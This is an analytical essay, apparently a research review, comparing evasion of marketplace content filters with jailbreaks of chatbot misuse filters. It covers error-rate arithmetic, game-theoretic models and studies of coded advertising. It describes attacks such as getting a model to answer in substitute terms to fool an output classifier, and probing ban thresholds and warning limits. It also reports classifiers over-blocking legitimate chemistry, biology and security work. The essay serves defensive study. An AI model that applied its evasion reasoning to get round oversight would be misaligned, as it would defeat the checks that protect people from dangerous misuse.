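# What illicit online marketplaces teach about adaptive evasion of AI misuse filters

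## How marketplace filters and AI misuse filters work

A filter is any automated check that blocks, removes or flags content or requests that break a service's rules. Most websites that let the public post advertisements, pictures or messages rely partly on filters to enforce their rules. For about two decades, people who sell drugs, sexual services or weapons online, and people who spread extremist material, have evaded filters by changing their wording, their pictures, their accounts or the places where they trade. Adaptive evasion means changing content or behaviour in response to a filter while pursuing the same forbidden aim.

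Companies that run AI chatbots face a newer version of the same problem. Their models can help someone break into a computer network or work on a dangerous pathogen, so the companies put filters around the models to prevent this. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that began collecting jailbreaks in early 2023 and let visitors vote on which ones worked. The marketplace record is much longer, so it may suggest which evasion habits chatbot companies should expect and which defences still work years after the people they target have learned about them. How far the comparison holds depends first on how similar the two sets of filters are.

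### Four checks on a marketplace

The crudest check is a list of forbidden terms, with software that blocks any post containing one. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, grant that such lists are easy to run and make for a clear policy. But sellers soon notice when a term is added and switch to another. The replacement is usually a coded word, which is an ordinary-looking word, phrase or emoji with a hidden meaning (researchers also say "jargon" or "euphemism"). Banning coded words blocks innocent posts too, because a ban on "pot" covers saucepans and flowerpots as well as marijuana. According to Zhu and colleagues, a human moderator can usually tell from the sentence that a word has a second meaning, but may not know what it is. Some newer detectors learn coded words from the sentences around them.

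Matching detects copies of files that the operator already knows, so it misses a photograph that a dealer has just taken. Software reduces each uploaded image or video to a short fingerprint and compares it with a library of fingerprints of banned material. Perceptual hashes are the useful kind of fingerprint because they stay nearly the same when someone slightly alters the file. In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) judge matching well suited to material that circulates repeatedly.

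Operators screen new material with a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely content is to be forbidden. The filter acts on anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A classifier can catch an advertisement nobody has seen before if it resembles the training examples. Shenkman and colleagues compare a classifier that fits its examples too closely to a student who has memorised the answers to a test. They also doubt that software can judge context. The same photograph of baked goods may be innocent in one post and an offer of drugs in another.

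Account enforcement suspends or restricts a user's account based on evidence from many actions, whereas the other checks each block a single item. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation on encrypted services, lists evidence that does not depend on content, including account details, internet address, and how much and how often someone posts. Rewording an advertisement does not change any of these.

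People handle cases that these checks miss. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on moderation, describes platforms that combine paid or volunteer moderators, user reports, fixed rules and trained models. A fixed rule might delete any post that enough users have reported. The online marketplace eBay uses a mix of this kind, with systems that block or remove some listings and send others to human reviewers. According to eBay's *2025 Global Transparency Report*, its product-safety software blocked 21 million potentially unsafe listings that year, and the company suspended more than 55,000 accounts for prohibited items and intellectual-property violations.

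### The layers around a chatbot

A chatbot company runs all four of these checks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, lists blocklists, hash-matching, classifiers and account restrictions, along with human review and an appeals process. In a chat, the model is the supplier, and its developer can also train it to refuse. A marketplace has no equivalent, because its filter stands between two people who both want the deal.

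Trained refusal is a partial defence, and its strength varies considerably between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattack requests, the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model takes so much time and money that its refusals can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas a company can update a small separate classifier far more often.

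Those separate classifiers form the next layer. Some read the user's request before the model answers, and others read the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used to run one of each. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers could get the model to write its answer in substitute terms, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. This is the same coded-word problem, except that here the model uses the code too. Their replacement classifier scores the answer together with the request.

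When a classifier detects possible misuse, the company can respond in several ways. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer the model's reply and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the reply. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic added a softer option, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model and notifies the user.

Later review looks for patterns across many messages. Anthropic's software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign whose messages look unremarkable one at a time. This requires stored data, and for Fable 5 the company began to require that all traffic, including that of business customers, be retained for 30 days. OpenAI's detection systems also analyse behaviour as well as content, according to its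 *Our commitment to community safety*.

A ban is the last in a series of penalties. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of the developer's product, but the guide tells developers that such a block works only if they stop the person from opening a new account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but the total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous.

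### Two error rates and a worked example

Filters make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items a filter flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of forbidden items it lets through. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every item.

How well marketplace filters and AI misuse filters work in practice also depends on how rare the forbidden items are. If one in a thousand of a million messages is malicious, a filter with a 1% false positive rate and a 5% miss rate will catch 950 malicious messages and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

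| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 95% of the malicious messages, but about 91% of its flags are wrong. In general, if *p* is the malicious share of traffic, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the miss rate, the share of flags that are right is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. When *p* is tiny, that share depends mostly on *f*. Quoting a filter's "accuracy" hides how many of its flags are wrong. Software that labelled every item harmless would be right 99.9% of the time on this traffic, compared with 99.0% for the filter in the table. Shenkman and colleagues give a similar example to explain why they find such figures practically meaningless.

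If the operator raises the threshold so that the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and the miss rate rises to 20%, the filter catches 800 malicious messages instead of 950 and wrongly flags 999 harmless users instead of 9,990. Most operators will accept that tradeoff. A filter set loosely, like this one, acts only on high scores and lets doubtful cases through. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, acknowledged the tradeoff in January 2025 when he announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before they removed a post. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," he said. Meta later reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. On the traffic in the table, a filter with a 5% miss rate would need a false positive rate of about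 0.01% to reach 90%. Meta still counted more than 36 million wrong removals on Facebook in a single quarter.

Chatbot companies face the same pressure to keep false positives low. Piet and colleagues list an "exceptionally low" false positive rate among the conditions for deploying a jailbreak detector. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse about 0.1% of exchanges in a collection of ordinary chats. In a trial, their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, counting both correct and mistaken flags, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

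Part of that improvement came from checking in two stages. In one version, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. A marketplace that sends doubtful listings to human reviewers also checks in two stages, but its second stage is slower.

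An average error rate can hide a group of people who bear most of the errors. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's earlier classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two standard examinations for AI models. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier questions and 26% of the expert-level ones. This difference matters because account enforcement relies on counting flags. At a 1% false positive rate, someone who sends a hundred innocent messages can expect one flag. Someone who sends twenty malicious messages can expect nineteen at a 5% miss rate, so the operator can easily tell the two apart. But a chemist who asks twenty expert questions can expect about five flags at the 26% rate, which makes them harder to distinguish from a malicious user.

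Counting flags is still the best defense against persistence. If a filter had a 5% miss rate and each new version of a forbidden request were an independent attempt, an evader would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some evaders learn from each failure and others repeat the same failed trick, but a filter that ignores a user's earlier flags lets them keep trying without penalty.

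How loosely an operator sets a filter depends on how much harm a miss would do. If letting one forbidden item through does *L* times the harm of wrongly blocking a harmless one, blocking makes sense whenever the probability that the item is forbidden exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 10, perhaps a fair guess for a dubious advertisement, that threshold is about 9%. With *L* at 10,000 it is 0.01%, and the operator should block nearly anything that touches the subject. Anthropic reasoned along these lines with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block although they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It said that Fable 5's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that isn't directly comparable with Cunningham and colleagues'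 share of traffic. For biology, the company went further and blocked almost every question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Diversion also makes a strict filter less frustrating for users, since those wrongly flagged still get an answer.

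### Who evades filters, and what they want

Sellers want strangers to find and understand their advertisements. Disguise makes both harder, and it has a legibility limit, the point past which the intended readers can no longer understand the advertisement. Sellers who trade under one name for a long time also want to keep the account and any reputation they have built on it. Buyers have less to hide because they mostly search and ask. They need to learn the current codes, preferably without drawing attention to themselves or being defrauded. Propagandists want to reach many people, including some who know no codes, which limits how heavily they can disguise a video. But they can post many copies and may not mind losing most of them.

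OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) names scammers, malicious hackers, covert influence operations and authoritarian governments among the users whose accounts the company has closed. People who misuse chatbots want usable help from the model, and one good answer may be enough. They have no public to reach at that stage, so a disguised request has to make sense only to the model. Security researchers attack the same filters with permission, to prove that a break is possible rather than to use it. Anthropic, for example, invites them to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Much of what companies publish about jailbreaks comes from such testers, who may be more skilled and more patient than the average criminal.

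Given the arithmetic above, the largest group may well be ordinary users whom a filter has wrongly blocked. Anthropic's early biology classifier stopped people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or study for a course, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. Users blocked in this way rephrase their questions. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In both cases the operator sees a blocked request followed by a more innocent-sounding one, and may be unable to tell from the text which user was lying. Anthropic concedes that penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's system with permission, differs from crime only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. It planned to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit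 access to users it knew to be legitimate.

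## What theory predicts about people who adapt to a filter

When a filter blocks a post, its author can disguise it, post it elsewhere or give up. Sociologists have studied such choices mostly with the mafia in mind, computer scientists with junk email and criminologists with burglary. Their theories yield predictions that researchers can check against what sellers and chatbot users do.

### The identification problem

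Criminals need strangers to find them, but any of those strangers may be a detective. In *Codes of the Underworld*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta examines how criminals cope when they cannot advertise freely. Chris Blattman's *The difficulties of criminal coordination* quotes the book's opening case. In 1991 a Canadian woman who wanted her husband killed looked in the Yellow Pages and contacted a firm called Guns for Hire, which staged Wild West shows. She paid $2,000 to a detective posing as a hit man, and went to jail.

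The identification problem is that a seller must be recognisable to buyers but not to the police or, online, to filters and moderators. A coded word partly solves this, because buyers who know the word can search for it, while a filter that lacks it treats the post as ordinary. But new buyers must be able to learn the code, and a moderator can usually learn it the same way.

Using the code also proves little about the user. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Criminal ISO other criminals*, Gambetta quotes a professional thief who warned that informers and some outsiders pick up underworld language. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, a study of darknet markets (hidden websites for illegal trade), distinguishes signals that are easy to fake from those that take money, effort or risk and are therefore more convincing. Coded language is easy to fake, since a swindler can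 post the same emoji as a real dealer.

Sellers therefore add other evidence that they are genuine. *Drug dealers gone digital* (Bakken, 2021) sorts 173 Facebook profiles of drug dealers into professional, private and cultural personas, each of which used pictures, text and personal details differently to win trust. Bakken describes the skill as attracting wanted attention while avoiding risk. Any detail a dealer adds to reassure strangers also gives the operator more to detect.

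### Games between evaders and filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. The filter gives each word a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and blocks a message whose total score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is over the threshold by an amount *gap*. If change *i* costs the spammer *w*ᵢ and lowers the score by *d*ᵢ, the spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total cost Σ*w*ᵢ that satisfy Σ*d*ᵢ ≥ *gap*. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting through. Dalvi and colleagues note that nobody would alter spam emails "to the point where they no longer help sell his product".

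The researchers tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and usually lost one unit for each word it added or replaced. They compared an ordinary filter with one designed to anticipate the spammer's best move.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
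|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding innocent words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter estimates the probability that a message is spam disguised in the easiest way available. When the spammer added words, this filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. It rated legitimate email that resembled undisguised spam as less suspicious, because a spammer would have disguised the message. The test favored the anticipating filter, however, because the filter was given the spammer's options and the difficulty of each, while the spammer assumed that the filter had not changed.

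In the version with added words, the researchers let both sides keep adapting, and the game never settled. The spammer added innocent words, and the retrained filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped them, the next filter lost the association, and the words became useful again. A filter trained only on recent examples may therefore be vulnerable to old tricks.

Real spammers also have to find out what a filter blocks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that spammers already know this, and studied how an evader could learn enough about a filter to attack it. They found efficient ways to do so for filters that add up weighted features, as many spam filters do, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

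In the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the operator publishes the filter first, and everyone it judges, honest or not, can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person with features *x* switches to accepted features *y* only if the cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2. The operator does best by basing the filter on features that are hard to change. A spammer can easily replace a suspicious word, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, this approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only slightly. It requires a rough idea of the cost of each change, and for some cost functions finding a nearly optimal filter is computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust alternative,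 because details leak and outsiders can often infer a filter's rules from its decisions.

Making evasion harder can also burden honest people. Suppose a marketplace scores accounts on their trading history, and honest sellers have at least 5 points while drug dealers have at most 4. An extra point usually costs 1, and being admitted is worth 2. If the marketplace requires 5 points, a dealer with 4 will buy another and get in. If it requires 6, the dealer would have to spend 2, gains nothing by doing so, and stays out. But an honest seller with 5 points now has to buy one too, and a seller for whom a point costs 2 or more is excluded. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) similarly shows that making a classifier harder to game widens the gap between the burden on disadvantaged people and the burden on advantaged people.

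Operators rarely know how hard it is for each person to evade a filter. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers an operator who must learn by deploying one filter after another and watching how people respond. The paper compares the operator's results with those of the best single filter in hindsight, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that filter. For the same reason, stored posts are a poor test of a new filter, since people wrote them to get past the old one.

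### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a blocked activity moves to another place, method or product. Critics of crime prevention have long argued that it makes blocking pointless. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) analysed it using "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. According to *Displacement*, a review of the empirical literature, offenders are most likely to switch when the alternative is familiar or shares these properties with the crime they had planned. A dealer who loses a profile on one social network is more likely to open another on a similar network than to take up burglary.

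*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures that make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the cases where evaluators had looked for it. In 27%, it found signs that crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. One explanation is that offenders overestimate a measure's reach. When crime did move, less was displaced, on average, than was prevented.

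The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that these percentages are only a general guide. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement. Researchers know much more about crime that moves to nearby streets than about offenders who change their methods. The rates from street crime may not apply online, because a seller can open an account on another site in minutes, although buyers may not follow.

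### Six predictions

1. Evaders use the cheapest trick that works. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game never pays for more changes than necessary. A later paper of the same name, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives an example from fraud: people who discover that one huge transaction attracts attention may make several smaller ones instead. Elaborate disguises should therefore be rare wherever a simple misspelling still gets through. If they were common on weakly filtered sites, the prediction would be wrong.

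2. Disguise stops at the legibility limit. Each extra layer costs a seller some customers who can no longer read the advertisement, and eventually the loss exceeds the benefit of passing the filter. Sellers who reach that point should leave or quit. Propagandists, with their wider audience, should get there sooner than dealers with regular customers.

3. Faster feedback speeds up adaptation. Suppose a bank's filter blocks transfers above a fixed secret amount somewhere between $1 and $1,024. A fraudster who halves the remaining range with each attempt will find the limit in ten attempts. That takes minutes if the bank answers at once and ten weeks if each answer takes a week. New tricks should appear sooner on services that block immediately than on those that remove posts later without notice.

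4. Working tricks spread by sharing. The games above have only one evader, so this prediction rests on simple arithmetic. If one new trick in twenty works, a hundred people working alone will need about 2,000 attempts to find one each. If the first to succeed tells the others, the group needs about 120. Near-identical tricks should therefore turn up in unconnected accounts within a short time. Coded words have to spread in order to work at all, whereas a seller can keep a method of altering photographs private. Popular tricks should also fail sooner, because moderators see more examples of them.

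5. Costly blocking causes displacement if a close substitute exists. An evader compares the cost of a better disguise with the cost of moving and the option of giving up. Cheap blocks should mostly lead to rewording. Expensive ones should push people towards similar services they already know, and if Guerette and Bowers' findings hold online, less activity will reappear there than disappeared. The closure of an entire market is a useful test because it removes the option of staying.

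6. Evasion fades when enforcement does. In Hardt and colleagues' game, people who gain nothing by changing stay as they are, so sellers should return to plain words once plain words are safe. The return may be slow. A seller who always writes in code never learns that the filter has become looser, and a code can outlive the filter if it also conceals the trade from the police or shows that the user belongs to a group.

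### How many tries pay off

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate what persistence is worth. Each try costs *c* and passes with probability *p*, which brings a gain of *g*. With probability *b* it instead leads to a ban, which costs the evader *K*. Otherwise the filter simply blocks it. A try is worth making when

*pg* > *c* + *bK*.

If the odds and stakes of a try never change, a try worth making once is worth repeating until one passes or the user is banned. If each try has a probability *p* of passing and *b* of leading to a ban, the chance that a pass comes first is *p*/(*p* + *b*). With *p* at 5% and *b* at 2%, that chance is about 71%, and it takes about 14 tries on average for either to happen.

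More realistically, people try their most promising idea first, and their chances fall from there. Suppose *p* starts at 20% and halves after every failure, a pass is worth 100, and each try costs 1. The table shows how many tries are worth making with a disposable account that costs 10 to replace, and with an established seller's account, which is worth 500 including the seller's reputation. It also covers a hidden ban, where the account appears to work but nobody can see its posts. If the owner of a disposable account wastes 30 more tries before noticing the ban, the loss rises from 10 to 40.

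| Account and type of ban | Loss from a ban | Tries worth making if *b* is 2% | Tries worth making if *b* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable, visible ban | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Disposable, hidden ban | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Established, visible ban | 500 | 1 | 0 |

Bans deter established sellers far more than people with disposable accounts. If the ban risk rises fivefold, people with disposable accounts lose only one try, so an operator might achieve more by making accounts harder to replace. Hidden bans have some of the same effect, but they deter only people who suspect they exist. Others carry on and waste their time, which may still be useful to the operator. An innocent person under a hidden ban also wastes time, and does not know there is a ban to appeal.

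Delaying a visible ban gives an evader more tries but makes it harder to tell which one caused the ban, so the evader learns less about the filter. If the delay allows twenty more tries and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. That may be a good tradeoff for an operator dealing with dubious advertisements, but a poor one where a single success could do serious harm.

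Fixed warning limits also let evaders learn how many blocked tries are safe. If a provider always bans an account on the third blocked try, an evader with disposable accounts can make two tries on each without risking a ban.

### How a prompt differs from an advertisement

Most of the identification problem disappears for a chatbot user, who does not need to find a trustworthy partner or build a reputation. The legibility limit is also looser, because a capable model can follow a rare language or a private code defined in the same message, either of which would baffle someone browsing advertisements. How far a user can disguise a request therefore depends on how much more the model can interpret than the classifier can. That difference may be large if the operator uses a small classifier to save money. But the user still has to understand the answer, so checking the output gives the operator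 another chance to catch a disguised request.

A marketplace's customers, competitors and outside researchers can all see a suspicious advertisement and report it, but usually only the company can see a chat. Users also cannot learn tricks by browsing each other's prompts, so tricks spread only if people publish them elsewhere, as visitors to the public jailbreak website did.

A chatbot user sees a refusal within seconds, while a seller may wait hours or days to learn whether a listing has survived. The third prediction therefore implies that chatbot users should adapt faster. However, it can be harder for them to recognise when they have succeeded. A seller can tell from incoming orders, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with an unfamiliar technical task may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

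Each try also costs almost nothing. In the model above, someone with a disposable account and a 2% ban risk finds five tries worthwhile when each costs 1, and seven when each costs 0.05. At the lower cost, the ban risk accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 expected cost of a try. When tries cost this little, account enforcement provides most of the deterrence, and a company that lets banned users return freely loses most of it.

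An advertisement has to stay up to reach buyers, so removing it a day late still prevents some sales. A chatbot company cannot take back an answer once the user has read it. Late enforcement therefore does little to stop someone who needs one dangerous piece of information, but it can still disrupt a scam that depends on weeks of generated messages.

A chatbot user can also leave more easily than a marketplace seller. A seller who moves to another marketplace may lose customers, but a chatbot user has no customers and can put the same request to a competitor's model within a minute. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the other model is a close substitute only if it can do the job. Someone with a task that most models can do can switch with almost no effort, while someone who needs the most capable model has more reason to stay and keep trying to get past its filters.

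## Coded words and emoji in collected advertisements

Sellers need strangers to find their advertisements, so researchers can find them too. Several teams have collected illicit posts in bulk and counted the tricks used to disguise them. The counts show fairly well what disguised advertisements look like, but they are less useful for learning why people write them that way or how long a particular disguise keeps working.

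### Twelve million posts on Twitter

One of the largest collections comes from Twitter (now X). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, searched the site from November 2022 to April 2023. They had no way to read everything on it, so they built a loop:

1. Search for known hashtags (searchable labels that users attach to posts) and for accounts already linked to illicit promotion, taking up to 100 recent posts per account.
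2. Run a classifier over the text of each post and each account profile.
3. Drop any search term if new illicit posts make up less than 1% of its results.
4. Extract new hashtags and accounts from the posts just found, and search again.

A loop like this grows fast. While assembling training examples, the researchers started with fewer than ten hashtags about drugs and pornography and found posts in ten illicit categories. By March 2023, the automated version had produced 1.28 million search terms, far more than Twitter's search limits allowed, so from then on they used a random sample of about 60,000. In total, they scanned more than 53 million posts and classified 12,401,082 of them, from 580,530 accounts, as illicit promotion.

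When the researchers checked 500 of the posts the classifier had flagged, 94.2% of the flags were correct, which implies roughly 700,000 errors among the 12.4 million. On a random sample of ordinary Twitter traffic, 96.8% of its flags were correct. Few were false because the false positive rate there was only 0.12% and illicit promotion was common, making up between 2.7% and 4.8% of posts on the six days tested.

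Pornography and sexual services made up 70% of the collected advertisements, gambling 13%, drugs 8% and weapons less than 1%. Almost half the posts were in Chinese. The researchers also counted gambling and surrogacy because sellers often advertised them in places where they are against the law, although Twitter's rules did not list them as illegal. These two categories made up about one in seven posts, some of which may have had no filter to evade.

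### Where sellers hid the offer

To find out how the posts got through, Wang and colleagues read 500 from each category and sorted the tactics into three groups. One was adding popular, harmless hashtags. The median illicit post carried five hashtags, compared with zero for the other posts they collected. Gambling promoters, for example, attached football hashtags during the 2022 World Cup. Such hashtags may confuse a classifier, but they also show the advertisement to football fans, and an honest advertiser might use them for that reason alone.

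Coded words were the second tactic. The researchers identified 108 of them by hand and found at least one in 31.21% of all the posts. Many named a product after something of similar colour or shape, and others used ordinary job titles for roles in the trade. The true share is probably higher, since a hand-made list misses any code its makers did not recognise. Still, up to 69% of the posts may have contained no coded words, and the researchers were surprised that Twitter had let through some drug advertisements that were recognisable from their text alone. This fits the prediction that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

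The third tactic was to keep the main text innocent and put the offer elsewhere, such as in a username, a profile description, an image, a video or the answer options of a poll. In one post, the text was a harmless English sentence, while the username and pictures advertised forged certificates. A gambling promoter put the sales pitch and contact details into a poll. The seller loses few customers this way because a person sees the whole post, but the tactic works only against a filter that reads just part of it.

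Most of the advertisements led buyers away from Twitter. Wang and colleagues extracted 212,689 distinct contacts, including 164,782 web addresses and 37,621 accounts on five messaging services. In a sample of 200 posts with contacts, 59% disguised them with coded language or odd formatting, such as replacing a messaging service's name with an emoji that resembles its logo. Other sellers gave no contact and invited buyers to send a private message, which let the sellers choose whom to answer.

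A contact is harder to disguise than a product because a buyer can guess roughly what a coded word means but needs the exact account name. A seller with several Twitter accounts may also want to give the same contact on all of them, which can reveal that the accounts belong together. Two accounts that together posted 6,328 advertisements for stolen data gave the same messaging contact. Shared contacts would not have exposed most sellers, however, because the researchers could extract a contact for only 28% of the accounts. When they grouped accounts by shared contacts, 93.5% of the groups contained only one account.

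### How long the posts lasted

Wang and colleagues report that more than 90% of illicit posts survived for two months and about 21% were still up after six. The two figures describe different posts, because the researchers took eight groups, each from a different week, and checked all of them four times between 10 April and 1 May 2023. The figures therefore don't show that most of a single set of posts disappeared between the second month and the sixth.

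| Week of posting | Approximate age at last check | Still up at first check | Still up at last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 October 2022 | 26 weeks | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| 31 October–6 November | 25 weeks | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| 5–11 December | 20 weeks | 57.8% | 55.9% |
| 12–18 December | 19 weeks | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| 16–22 January 2023 | 14 weeks | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| 23–29 January | 13 weeks | 98.2% | 97.1% |
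| 27 February–5 March | 8 weeks | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| 6–12 March | 7 weeks | 94.7% | 93.0% |

No group lost as much as five percentage points during nearly three weeks of checks. If age explained the differences between groups, the mid-December posts should have lost about 18 points in one week, falling to the level of posts made a week earlier. The January posts also survived better than the March posts, although they were about six weeks older. Survival within a group can only fall with age, so the groups must have differed in some other way.

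Twitter may have removed many of the older posts in a few waves before April, the mix of sellers may have changed from week to week, or the crawler may have reached some groups sooner after posting than others. The crawler could not count posts that Twitter had removed before it reached them, so the survival rates are probably too high for all eight groups. The table shows that many illicit posts stayed up for months, but it cannot be used to estimate reliably the chance that a post that has lasted two months will last six.

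In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected videos harmful to teenagers on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and checked in January 2026 which were still available. On Kwai, 95.9% of the videos from December and 96.4% of those from October were still up, but only 38.3% of those from June. China began a nationwide crackdown on such content in September, after the June videos appeared but before the October ones did, so the crackdown may explain the gap better than age does.

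Wang and colleagues' figures on accounts are more informative. Of the posts that had disappeared, 92% were gone because Twitter had suspended the accounts behind them. When the researchers checked 153,921 of the accounts in April 2023, Twitter had suspended 21% of them. The suspended accounts had averaged 87 illicit posts each, and the live ones three. On those averages, the suspended accounts had produced almost 90% of the illicit posts found from the sample.

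Much of the gap could have arisen even if Twitter was not counting each account's offences. Suppose every illicit post had a 1% chance of getting its account suspended, regardless of the account's history. An account with three posts would then face a 3% risk of suspension, and one with 87 posts a 58% risk. Whether or not Twitter counted offences, a seller who can easily open new accounts does better by spreading posts across many of them.

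The researchers also compared short-lived posts with long-lived ones by category, wording, writing style and type of account. The only significant difference they found was that the accounts behind the short-lived posts had published more illicit posts, 379 on average against 62. This is some evidence that clever wording did not keep posts up, although a coded word might still help a post pass an initial check that the researchers could not observe. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues say that disguised videos on Douyin and Kwai were significantly more likely to survive the first month. Their table of survival rates does not separate disguised videos from plain ones, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

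### Emoji in escort advertisements

Research on sex trafficking shows that counting an emoji is easy, but establishing that its author meant something by it is much harder.

Whitney, Jennex and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Want to Get Caught?*, proposed that traffickers were using emoji to get around the keywords that police search for. The later journal version, *The Use of EMOJIS in Online Human Sex Trafficking Ads* (Whitney, Elkins and colleagues, 2023), describes 8,744 advertisements from southern California, posted in February and March 2017 on Backpage, a classified-advertising site that the FBI later shut down. The researchers had no record of which advertisements involved trafficking, so they split them by whether they contained keywords that earlier work had linked to trafficking, and tested whether certain emoji were more common alongside those keywords.

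Some emoji were more common in advertisements with a keyword suggesting youth, though mostly by small margins. The emoji that the researchers ranked as the strongest sign of a minor appeared in 4.3% of those advertisements and 3.1% of the others. The keywords were themselves poor evidence of a minor, because they included "new" and "girl", and nearly half of all the advertisements contained at least one.

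The result for payment was larger but rested on only 136 advertisements that used a payment keyword. An emoji thought to stand for money appeared in 21 of them (15%), compared with 6% of the other advertisements. Of the 565 advertisements with that emoji, 544 had no payment keyword. Whitney and colleagues inferred that emoji were replacing the words police already knew. Their evidence that the emoji means money is that it appears with the keyword, while their evidence for replacement is that it usually appears without it. But the second observation fits equally well with people using a popular emoji as decoration. The advertisements also cover only a single month, so they cannot show emoji replacing words over time.

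In a 2017 interview with KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, a member of the research team recommended requiring about five indicators before treating an advertisement as suspicious, because legitimate sex workers caused many false positives. With cut-offs of four or five indicators, the method picked out about 35 advertisements in the month. The team scaled this up to 420 a year, noted that this was about a third of the number of trafficking cases reported in California, and called the proportion reasonable. However, one case can involve several advertisements, and a plausible total does not show that any particular advertisement was correctly flagged.

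*Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) used case outcomes, which the Backpage study lacked. The research team gathered 1,586 advertisements from 318 closed investigations in seven American states and used case records to decide which involved trafficking under federal law. Emoji did not help predict trafficking. Those representing money or sexual services were slightly more common in trafficking advertisements than in others, but they were most common where the team could not determine the outcome. Sex workers who advised the study said that emoji were simply a marketing tool, used to save space in advertisements with a character limit and to catch the eye.

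Advertisements with a disguised phone number, by contrast, were almost twelve times as likely to involve trafficking. Advertisers spelled out digits or put spaces or emoji between them, apparently to stop software from collecting the number. The link did not hold for massage advertisements, which usually pose as legitimate businesses and have no reason to hide a number. As on Twitter, the disguise that mattered was of the contact details rather than the product.

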